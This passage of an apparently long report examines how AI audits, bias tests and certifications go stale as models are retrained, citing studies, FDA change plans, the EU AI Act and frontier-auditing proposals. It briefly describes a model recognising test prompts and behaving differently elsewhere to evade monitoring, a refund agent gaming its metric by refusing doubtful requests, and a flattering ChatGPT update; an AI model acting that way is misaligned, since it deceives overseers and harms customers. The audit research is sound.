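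Providers can also interfere with monitoring. A provider that recognises a monitor's requests could send those to the old model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that this could create detectable inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Interference can also be unintentional. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for requests made through OpenRouter, which makes single-token checks there more expensive.

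The model may recognise a test, since no customer sends the letter "x" every hour and benchmark questions are often easy to identify. A capable model could behave well on test prompts and differently elsewhere, and the monitor would show no change. Test prompts that resemble real requests and change from week to week are harder to recognise. But to compare answers to new prompts, the shop needs both the old version and the current one. Once the developer has withdrawn the old version, the shop has only its saved answers to earlier prompts.

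## How long does an audit of a retrained model stay valid?

After a code change, an auditor can read the diff and judge which earlier findings it might affect. If a change alters only the invoice screen, the finding that the program stores passwords safely probably still holds. Nobody can make that judgement from a diff of a model's weights, so after retraining, any earlier finding might not hold for the new version.

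Knowing what the developer meant to change doesn't help much in judging which audit results still hold. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) gave language models narrow extra training, then compared their old and new answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. After training on 2,000 medical questions, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions and 9.9% of the rest. Most of the questions weren't medical, so two-thirds of the changed answers were on other subjects. On those subjects, 7.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but the switches mostly cancelled out, so accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

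In another experiment, researchers trained the same model to file science and technology news under business. It learned to do so, but about 90% of the answers that changed were to questions unrelated to sorting news. In the training examples, "Business" was always option C, and the model had partly learned to pick C. An auditor who knew the update's purpose would have checked the news stories and missed most of its effects.

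### Hiring tools in New York City

According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use an automated tool for hiring decisions only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race or gender category, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as the category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most favoured category. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

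According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), these audits use historical data from the tool's actual use. If the records cover the year before the audit, some of the evidence will be almost two years old when the audit expires. The vendor may have retrained the tool several times by then, but the one-year rule depends only on the audit's date.

Yearly audits of the same tools could eventually show how quickly impact ratios change, but only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months, and enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's own agency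 had found one. The review tested whether employers followed the law, not whether the tools' bias had changed.

### One audit, repeated for 13 months

Facchini tested the assumption behind a one-year rule by repeating the same audit three times. Each language model read a pitch for an AI language-learning product and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times, making 5,400 decisions per run.

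The rounds took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and used 248,400 calls to models from five providers. Most of the calls came in the last round, when six models each judged six pitches.

Three of the four models from the first round were withdrawn before the second. On May 14, 2026, Together AI stopped hosting DeepSeek-V3.1 on the service Facchini was using. Mistral retired its model on May 31, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day. Under a rule like New York's, an audit of any of these models would have remained valid for more than three months after the model was withdrawn.

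Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. In 2025 it invested an average of €16,950 more in founders with an elite education, and a year later €12,966 more. Relative to the spread of the model's investments, the premium fell to about four-fifths of its original size, from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.37. A preference for founders with French names over those with White American names disappeared. Facchini's prompts were byte-for-byte identical both times, so they can't explain the changes.

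Each run had 5,400 decisions, but the profiles used only 36 names. A model may react oddly to a particular name, so its decisions about that name aren't independent, which makes chance harder to rule out. The fall in the elite premium is statistically significant if every decision counts separately, but not in a stricter test that treats each name as one unit. The stricter test does show that the nine effects Facchini measured changed, taken together. A change that large would occur by chance about once in 200 times.

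The companies' newer models also favoured elite founders, but by different amounts:

| Provider | Model in September 2025 | Extra investment in elite founders | Successor in September 2026 | Extra investment in elite founders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €16,950 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | €31,421 | V4 Pro | €75,055 |
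| Mistral | Large 2411 | €24,084 | Large 2512 | €19,691 |

Of these changes, only DeepSeek's remains statistically significant after correcting for testing many effects at once, and its bias also changed form. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the difference in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An audit that measured only investment size would have reported a large improvement.

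Mistral's result also depends on the measure. The premium fell slightly in euros but rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations, because the new model's investments varied much less.

GPT-4.1's premium barely changed in the five weeks between the September and October 2026 runs, but the premium for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, even though the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated each run only once, so the rise could be a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs. Either way, an auditor who measured 0.71 in September would have been wrong to expect the same figure in October.

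The companies using these models can't control when their audits go out of date. Facchini read the policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model in the study, although their general policies promised six. OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8 and disclosed this in its changelog, but not in the model's responses.

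### Does a bias belong to one model or to many?

Elite founders received more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across ten models. In the last round, the premium was clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, probably because developers train them on similar data, but that an audit provides evidence about only one model on one date.

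In Facchini's theory, how long an audit stays valid depends on where the audited property resides and who controls changes to the model. If many models share a bias and the provider decides when to replace them, the bias can outlast the evidence for it. An auditor could test a series of models and report what they have in common. Alternatively, the company using the model could control changes itself, for example by running its own copy of an open model.

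On these results, a regulator could have relied on the 2025 audit in 2026 to tell whether such models favour elite universities, but not whether the premium was below some limit, because the premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations across the 16 runs.

The evidence for the theory is still thin. All ten models showed the premium, but even if they were a random sample of all such models, up to about a quarter of models could lack it, at 95% confidence (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Facchini also chose this bias partly because it was large and present across models, which makes it a poor guide to how often biases persist. Education isn't a protected characteristic like race or sex, and developers may work harder to remove illegal biases. Facchini developed the theory after the first two rounds, so those results don't test its predictions. The study also didn't examine flaws peculiar to a single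 model, which, according to the theory, should disappear when the provider replaces that model.

### An audit of TikTok, three years later

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, change constantly as well. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits of what influences the videos TikTok recommends. They ran pairs of automated accounts that scrolled through 250 videos per session. In each pair, one account treated every video the same, while the other behaved differently, for instance by liking certain videos or watching them for longer. The more the two feeds diverged, the more that behaviour had influenced the recommendations.

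The main earlier study found that following a creator had the strongest effect on recommendations, but more than three and a half years later, Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time did. They repeated some of their own tests within a short period and got the same results, so random variation in the recommendations doesn't explain the difference.

A change in TikTok's algorithm may not explain it either. The "follow" button on TikTok's website didn't seem to work even for ordinary users, and records the team obtained from TikTok suggested the system may have ignored the automated accounts' likes and follows in some tests. The team had also rewritten the audit software because the website had changed, and had changed parts of the method that could have distorted the original results. A different measure of divergence could by itself produce completely different findings.

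Reproducing the audits took about nine person-months over five months. Few organisations will do that much work often enough to notice when an audit's findings no longer hold. Facchini's audit was much easier to repeat because it needed only saved prompts and paid access to the models.

### How comparing two versions can mislead

An auditor who still has the old version can test both versions on the same cases, but Ceross and Zhu show that this comparison can be badly wrong when used to measure the size of a gap between two groups.

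Suppose a hospital uses a model to identify patients who need treatment. The old version finds 50% of these patients in both group A and group B. The new version still finds 50% in group A but 55% in group B, so the gap has grown from zero to five points. An auditor tests both versions on 2,000 patients from group A and 500 from group B, all of whom need treatment.

The old version's two rates will rarely be equal in a sample. Group A might come out two points ahead in one sample and two points behind in another. These errors would average out to zero if the auditor kept track of which group was ahead. But many audits report only the size of the gap, which can't be negative, so the old version appears to have a gap of about two points on average. The new version's gap is large enough that chance seldom reverses it, so its average estimate is almost right, at about five points. When the auditor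 subtracts one gap from the other, the update appears, on average, to have widened the gap by only about three points instead of five.

With 100 patients from group A and 25 from group B, the apparent increase is less than one point. Averaging ten audits cuts the random variation by about two-thirds but doesn't remove the error, so the auditor becomes more confident in the wrong figure. In simulations of ten periods with the larger samples, standard 95% confidence intervals contained the true increase only 12% of the time. Even so, 58% of these audits correctly concluded that the gap had grown, and none reached a wrong conclusion.

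In other simulations, where the average gap had grown by two points and the samples were small, one statistical method also wrongly showed a reduction in 136 of 2,000 audits and correctly showed an increase in only 70.

Ceross and Zhu recommend reporting each group's results under both versions as well as the gap. Readers can then see whether the gap narrowed because one group did worse. In their example using US census records on employment, updating a model narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between White and Black people by 0.69 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When they weighted the records to represent the population, the gap for the same predictions widened by 0.53 points.

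### Which updates preserve the audited result?

An auditor could work out in advance which new versions of a model would leave the audit's finding intact, instead of auditing each one. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) develops a theory of how to do this.

Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and the bank wants to replace it with a different kind of model. The bank gives the auditor a sample of the old model's decisions and a description of the replacements it is considering. The auditor estimates the gap in approval rates, known as statistical parity, and then identifies the replacements with nearly the same gap, which Ajarra and Basu call the prospect class. The auditor doesn't need to know how the old model works.

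An earlier method, by Yan and Zhang, accepted an update only if the new model gave the same answers as the old one on a set of test cases. The cases had to be chosen so that any model that passed was almost certain to be nearly identical to the old one. Ajarra and Basu's approach allows individual decisions to change as long as the gap stays the same.

If the bank is considering M possible models, the number of cases that is enough to find one with the right gap is, up to a constant factor:

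n = (18 / ε²) × ln(8M / δ)

Here ε is the error the auditor will tolerate in the gap, and δ is the chance that the audit fails. For 1,000 candidate models, a tolerance of five percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 86,000 cases. Increasing the number of candidates to a million raises this only to about 136,000. Reducing the tolerance to one point, with the original 1,000 candidates, raises it to about 2.2 million. Finding every acceptable candidate can take more cases than finding one.

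Many kinds of model have adjustable numbers that can take any value, so M is infinite. Ajarra and Basu replace M with the SP dimension, which reflects how many different patterns of treatment the models can produce across the two groups. A fairness auditor cares how many women a model approves, not which ones, so many sets of decisions count as the same pattern. For three people and models that separate approvals from refusals with a straight line, this reduces eight possible sets of decisions to five. The number of cases an audit needs grows in proportion to the SP dimension and, as before, to 1/ε². If the models can produce every possible set of decisions on any number of people, no finite sample is enough.

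Real neural networks have limits, but the theory doesn't give a usable figure for a large language model. Ajarra and Basu tested the theory on two small datasets, replacing a simple statistical model with a random forest or a small neural network. With 1,000 cases, their estimate of the gap was off by 2.3 points on criminal defendants' records and by 0.8 points on students' school results. Both errors are larger than the half-point tolerance Ajarra and Basu used to decide whether an update preserved the gap.

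The theory's guarantee also covers only the metric the auditor chose. Suppose the bank's new model approves 20% of men and 10% of women. The gap is still ten points, so the update passes, but the impact ratio for women has fallen from 0.83 to 0.50. A model that approved 50% of men and 60% of women would pass too, because statistical parity does not depend on which group is ahead.

### Retraining a decision tree with fewer changes

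Developers can also change less of a model when they retrain it, so that the auditor has less to check. This is easiest with a decision tree, a model that people can read. It reaches a decision through a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60 and whether their blood pressure is above some level. But standard retraining rebuilds the tree from scratch, so the questions may change throughout.

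Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, made change itself count against a new tree. Their method, Keep-Regrow, looks for a tree with a low total penalty:

penalty = wrong answers + α × (number of nodes) + β × (number of changed nodes)

A node is a question or a final decision. The weight α penalizes complicated trees, and β penalizes changes. With β set to 1, changing three nodes without adding any is worthwhile only if it corrects more than three mistakes in the training data. If a question changes, every node below it also counts as changed, because different patients may now reach them.

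An auditor can therefore be sure that anyone whose whole path through the tree is unchanged will get the same decision as before.

On six datasets, Keep-Regrow produced trees more similar to the old ones than full retraining did, usually losing only a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy. It doesn't limit how many nodes can change, and because it chooses one node at a time, it may miss a better tree. The study didn't measure whether people audited the updated trees faster or more accurately. The method's main limitation is that language models aren't trees, so nobody can read them node by node.

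### Declaring in advance what an update may change

Usama and Qadir's method works on models whose inner workings nobody can interpret. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect, such as medical questions. Usama and Qadir call this declaration a declared change envelope. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of it so that nobody can alter it later unnoticed. After training, the developer runs the old and new versions on ordinary requests from outside the envelope and measures leakage, the rate at which their decisions differ. This doesn't require knowing the right answers.

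A successful test certifies that leakage is below a stated limit. As with the betting tests for silent changes, the developer can stop at any time. For a limit of 2% and a 5% chance of error, 451 requests are enough if no decisions differ. If the true rate is 1%, the test typically needs about 2,300 requests. The guarantee requires the requests to be a random sample of real traffic that the developer didn't use to train or choose the new version.

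Ordinary training seldom passes such a test. To reduce leakage, Usama and Qadir used anchoring, which adds a penalty during training whenever the new model departs from the old model's answers on a set of everyday prompts. The table shows the share of decisions that changed outside the envelope:

| Purpose of the update | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, anchored | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | Llama-3.1-8B, anchored |
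| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal questions | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Filing technology news under business | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Anchoring improved the news results partly because it stopped the model from learning to pick option C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options to remove that problem, anchoring still cut Qwen's leakage from 7.9% to 1.8%.

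None of the ordinary updates received a certificate for 5% leakage. With a suitable anchoring strength, all six anchored updates did, using between 200 and 1,750 requests. The anchored models kept nearly all of the intended change in how they filed news, but Qwen lost part of its small improvement on medical questions. Anchoring also worked on a larger version of Qwen with 72 billion parameters, but Mistral-7B usually did not receive a certificate even with anchoring.

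An earlier bias audit may no longer hold after an update, even with a certificate for 5% leakage. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of men and 40% of women, and half the applicants are women. If an update changes 5% of all decisions, and all the changes are rejections of women who would previously have been selected, the selection rate for women falls to 30% and their impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.75. If a group makes up a tenth of the applicants, the same 5% could change the decisions for half its members. The certificate doesn't rule out these worst cases.

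Similarly, in one of Usama and Qadir's experiments, an anchored update that taught Qwen false facts changed only 5.3% of decisions outside its envelope but about 90% of the answers to one type of question. They recommend certifying important parts of the traffic separately. For the hiring tool, this would mean a separate test for each group of applicants, so small groups would take longer to test.

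Leakage also accumulates over updates. After four ordinary updates, Qwen's decisions differed from the original model's on 19.0% of requests outside all the declared envelopes, and Llama's on 41.1%. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. The guaranteed limit is the sum of the limits for each update, so after 20 updates with a 5% limit it reaches 100% and no longer rules out anything. A developer who updates a model every week would reach that point in less than five months and would then need to compare the latest version directly with the one the auditor examined.

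The method works for multiple-choice answers and similar decisions, but it fails for open-ended conversation. When Usama and Qadir reran the unchanged models with requests grouped into batches of a different size, the substance of 11% to 21% of the responses changed. Because that variation already exceeds 10%, no update could qualify for even a 10% certificate, so an auditor has to test a chatbot's conversations again after each update.

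## How can a certificate cover something that keeps changing?

Anyone who certifies a changing product has to decide which later versions the certificate covers. Suppose a regulator certifies software that looks for strokes in brain scans. The manufacturer then changes the colour of a button, retrains the model on more scans, and starts selling the software for finding tumours. Most people would agree that the new colour needs no new assessment and that finding tumours does. The retrained model is harder to judge because it does the same job but might give a different answer for any patient.

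### When is an updated system still the same system?

Philosophers have long discussed a similar puzzle, whether the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship after sailors replace all its planks one by one. The strictest answer is that an object stays the same only while all its parts do. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, looks for a less strict rule because retraining is a normal part of an AI system's life. Under this rule, two versions are the same system if they perform the same function, have to meet the same requirements for working properly, and meet them to a compatible degree. The stroke detector could therefore remain the same system after retraining, but not after a switch to detecting tumours.

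What a certificate covers depends on how "compatible" is defined. Suppose two versions counted as the same system whenever their accuracy was within two percentage points. A version with 94% accuracy would be the same system as one with 92%, and the 92% version would be the same system as one with 90%, but the 94% and 90% versions would be different systems. If a certificate passed from version to version under this rule, accuracy could slowly decline in a way that a fixed baseline prevents.

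Existing schemes answer the question in four main ways:

| What the certifier approves | When the developer must come back | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One version | After any major change | The usual US rule for medical devices |
| One version and a list of future changes | When a change isn't on the list | US change plans for medical AI |
| The developer's process for making updates | When an update affects an approved property, or the process certificate expires | United Nations rules for vehicle software |
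| A version, on stated conditions | When a condition fails | Continuous authorisation of US government systems |

### Change plans for medical AI

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA usually evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. If the manufacturer needs to change it later, the FDA generally requires another submission. This approach suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its manufacturer could improve every few months.

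In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan should have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

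The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another submission. If a change fails its tests, the FDA recommends recording the failure and not making the change (*One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, 2026). The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. It also covers when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

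IMVARIA's Fibresolve shows how a plan works in practice. It helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only chest scans. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, version 2 uses the version 1 model instead. The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets, which were to identify more than 30% of patients with IPF (its sensitivity) and correctly rule out the disease in more than 80% of the others (its specificity). Version 2 also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

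In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83, and version 1 identified 34. Version 2 also correctly classified 191 of the other 217 patients as not having IPF, compared with 188 for version 1. These gains could be due to chance, but the test only had to rule out a serious decline. It did so comfortably, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

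The 10-point margin is generous for a device that starts with a sensitivity of 41%. A new version could identify only 32% of patients with IPF, missing more than a fifth of those that version 1 would have found, and still pass if the trial was large enough. Reusing the same 300 patients is also risky. The developers trained the models on other people, but if they tested many versions on these 300 and kept whichever passed, they could end up with one that passed by chance. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison provides little evidence of how either version would perform with newer scanners.

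Few manufacturers have used change plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Part of the gap arises because the first study's period begins before the FDA authorised the first plan, in the third quarter of 2023. The two studies probably also counted devices differently, because 168 is low for one year if the three-year total was 794.

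Dabek and colleagues say no one has yet identified the barriers. One may be that a manufacturer has to decide what it will want to change, and how to test those changes, before it has sold the first version. This is easier for routine retraining than for a new design.

Hospitals also need to know when a device has changed. In 74% of the plans, the manufacturer stated how it would notify users (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Of those plans, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, which a busy doctor could easily miss, and only 33% used a notice in the software.

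Change plans are harder to write for devices built on another company's model. A manufacturer can list the changes it intends to make, but not those that the model's developer will make. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* reports that FDA's 2026 request for comments on generative AI devices included a question about updates to such third-party models. The discussion paper suggests retesting a modified device on the capabilities that the manufacturer measured before the first sale.

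AI supervisors might be able to do some of the monitoring, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) raises the question of how to evaluate the supervisors. If a manufacturer uses an AI judge to choose which update to release, a high score from the same judge is weak evidence that the update is good. The paper therefore proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way.

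### The EU's rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act combines the first two approaches in the table. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, its provider must show through an assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change counts as substantial only if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the first one, much as a manufacturer can with an FDA change plan.

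Providers don't have to follow these rules yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, read the rule as a legal test of identity, because a substantially modified system no longer counts as the one the provider assessed. They also show that a permitted change can cause users to make new mistakes, even when it improves the system. Suppose a doctor has learned that the stroke detector raises too many alarms for older patients and discounts those alarms. If retraining fixes the problem and nobody tells the doctor, the doctor will start to dismiss real strokes. Telling users about every change would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley suggest setting thresholds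 in advance for which changes to disclose, and to whom.

The rule applies less clearly to gradual drift. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on past candidates and consults them when it ranks new ones. After six months, the notes have led it to favour people from two employers. The provider hasn't released an update, so there is no obvious day to ask whether a modification was substantial.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) identify the boundary between adaptation that the provider anticipated and substantial modification as a particular difficulty for agents. As of April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents whose behaviour changes during use. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted.

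The Act partly covers gradual drift, because providers must monitor their systems after sale and the systems must perform consistently throughout their lives. But gradual drift may not include an event that triggers a new assessment. The provider could create one by comparing the agent each month with the version originally assessed and treating any difference above a set limit as a modification. It could also stop new notes from affecting decisions until it has tested them as part of an update.

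### Approving the process that produces updates

Carmakers send software updates to vehicles that regulators have already approved. Under United Nations Regulation No. 156, which came into force in 2021, an authority certifies a carmaker's system for managing these updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. Before each update, the carmaker must work out which vehicles can take it and whether it affects any feature that needed approval, such as the brakes. The carmaker can release a new version of the music player under this certificate, but must go back to the approval authority if an update affects the approved braking system.

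A carmaker could follow every step and still release a faulty braking program. Saparning (2026) similarly argues in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that standards for managing AI establish whether a company followed the right procedures, not whether a particular system may run in a particular place. The UN rule partly addresses this problem because the authority still examines changes to the features that matter most, but the carmaker first decides whether an update affects those features.

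A company can test a training process by testing the models it produces. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* interprets the accuracy that a provider must declare under the AI Act as a property of the recipe (roughly, the data, settings and steps used in training), because the accuracy of one trained model may not match that of the next. Suppose a company trains 59 models from the same recipe, with different random choices each time, and all 59 meet the required accuracy. By the same reasoning as for a sample of unread code changes, the company can be 95% confident that the recipe produces a model that misses the required accuracy less than about 5% of the time.

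This is evidence about models that don't exist yet, which a certifier of a changing product needs, but neither the AI Act nor the FDA's plans explicitly call for it. Producing it requires 59 training runs, which is feasible for a small fine-tuned model but not for the largest ones, and the evidence stops applying when the developer changes the recipe. Even with a good recipe, the developer still has to test each new model before release, because one run in 30 might fail.

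### Authorisation that continues while the conditions hold

Before a US government system goes into use, a senior official must authorise it and accept the remaining risk. Traditionally, agencies repeated this about every three years. With continuous authorisation, the official instead relies on regular monitoring data and can withdraw the authorisation whenever the risk becomes too high.

FedRAMP, the programme that reviews cloud services for US agencies, has also loosened its control of individual changes. Providers used to need approval before making a significant change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* standard, introduced in 2025, sorts changes by type instead. Providers don't have to report routine changes, such as regular patches. They report moderate changes afterwards and the most far-reaching ones in advance. A move to a higher security category still requires a new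 assessment.

This saves a lot of waiting, but the provider chooses the category and has a reason to pick the lighter one. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, so it has a similar reason to conclude that its change was minor.

Developers can also misjudge a change in good faith. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an agent that tested scientific hypotheses. Its developers aimed to keep false discoveries below 10%. Replacing the agent's model might change only one line of its code, but the estimated rate of false discoveries on one benchmark was 8.2% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 78% with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

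A certifier can reduce the problem by basing categories on measurements. Every change to a model, even one labeled minor, would go through the same short test, and any change that made the model very different from the certified version would move to a stricter category. The certifier could also examine a random sample of the changes that developers call minor, and withdraw the lighter treatment from developers who often mislabel changes.

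### Safety cases tied to live measurements

Continuous authorisation works only if someone knows which conditions the original decision depended on. A safety case sets these out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, whose designs stay fairly stable. For AI systems, Lee and colleagues would link the claims to live measurements, so that the case changes with the system.

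Take the AI agent that handles refunds, in a company that requires a person to approve any refund above $500. Its safety case might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What reopens the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent can't pay out more than $500 without a person's approval | A proof about the payment code | A change to the payment code |
| Fewer than 2% of the refunds it approves are wrong | A test on past requests, then a weekly check by staff | A new model or prompt, or a weekly result above 2% |
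| Staff notice most wrong refunds above $500 | A monthly trial with planted errors | A poor result, or a large rise in the number of requests |

If the company replaces the model, it has to test the second claim again, but the proof for the first still holds. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a way of keeping records that shows which evidence still holds after a change. Each piece of evidence is recorded with the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

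The list of dependencies has to be complete. If the new model also writes the summaries that staff read before they approve large refunds, the third claim depends on the model as well, and the table above is wrong. Lee and colleagues also warn that the developer of a rented model may update it without notice. The company would then have no event to record, so it would need to monitor the model for changes.

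When a claim fails, the certificate can lapse automatically. Saparning proposes a digital certificate that has an expiry date, that an authority could revoke, and that hospitals, insurers or other software could check. But a sudden lapse can do harm if a hospital loses a tool in the middle of a shift, so the certificate should specify what happens next. For example, users might return to the last certified version, or a person might approve every decision until the developer has fixed the problem.

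Live measurements also encourage developers to improve whatever the certificate measures. The second claim in the table counts only wrong approvals, so the refund agent could satisfy it by refusing every doubtful request. The measured result would improve, but honest customers would lose money. Measuring wrong refusals too would fix this particular gap, but only if someone thought to do it.

Saparning's scheme scores a system from 0 to 100 in five areas, including alignment with human goals, and approves it only if every score reaches its threshold. This stops a high score in one area from offsetting a low one in another, but somebody still has to score alignment as a number. Srivastava's approach seems safer because it uses no overall score and never treats an unresolved claim as safe. Claims that nobody can measure well then stay in the safety case as judgements, which a named person can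 revisit on a fixed date.

### Continuous assurance for frontier AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, apply similar ideas to the companies that develop the most capable models. They would match the timing of each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger separate reviews. Automated monitors would continuously track how deployed models behave.

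They also define four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical length | How auditors deal with later changes | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A few weeks | Little follow-up, so the conclusions soon go out of date | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Several months | They confirm that the model in use is the one they examined | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | They monitor continuously, and a material change automatically downgrades the certificate | Several million dollars a year |
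| 4 | Continuous | They also use methods meant to catch a company that deliberately hides changes | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 3, they could see every major training run and release. Level 1 was the best that existed in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues published their proposal. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if large investments began soon.

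Level 3 depends on defining how much an AI system must change before it needs a new certificate, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on this. Financial auditors, by contrast, have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter. If the threshold for AI systems is too low, the certificate will keep lapsing over trivial updates and people will learn to ignore the warnings. If it is too high, the certificate will cover a system that the auditors would hardly recognise.

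Developers' own promises contain some possible thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before the model is released to the public. These are natural points for a review, but a model already in use can also change in important ways. For example, a 2025 update to ChatGPT caused it to flatter users.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, dealt with this by counting accumulated change. It called for a full new assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. A model met that threshold after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with how efficiently the developer used it, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The rule covered small updates that added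 up, even if each seemed too minor to need an assessment. But Anthropic itself decided when it had reached the threshold, and it ran the tests.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the timetable Brundage and colleagues suggest, a yearly audit is about right for a company's governance but far too infrequent for its models' behaviour. Three of the four models in Facchini's first audit had disappeared within a year. An annual auditor could still check whether, over the past 12 months, the company ran every retest it had promised and what it did about the failures. This finding would remain valid after the models change because it concerns what the company did.

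### Approving an endless series of versions

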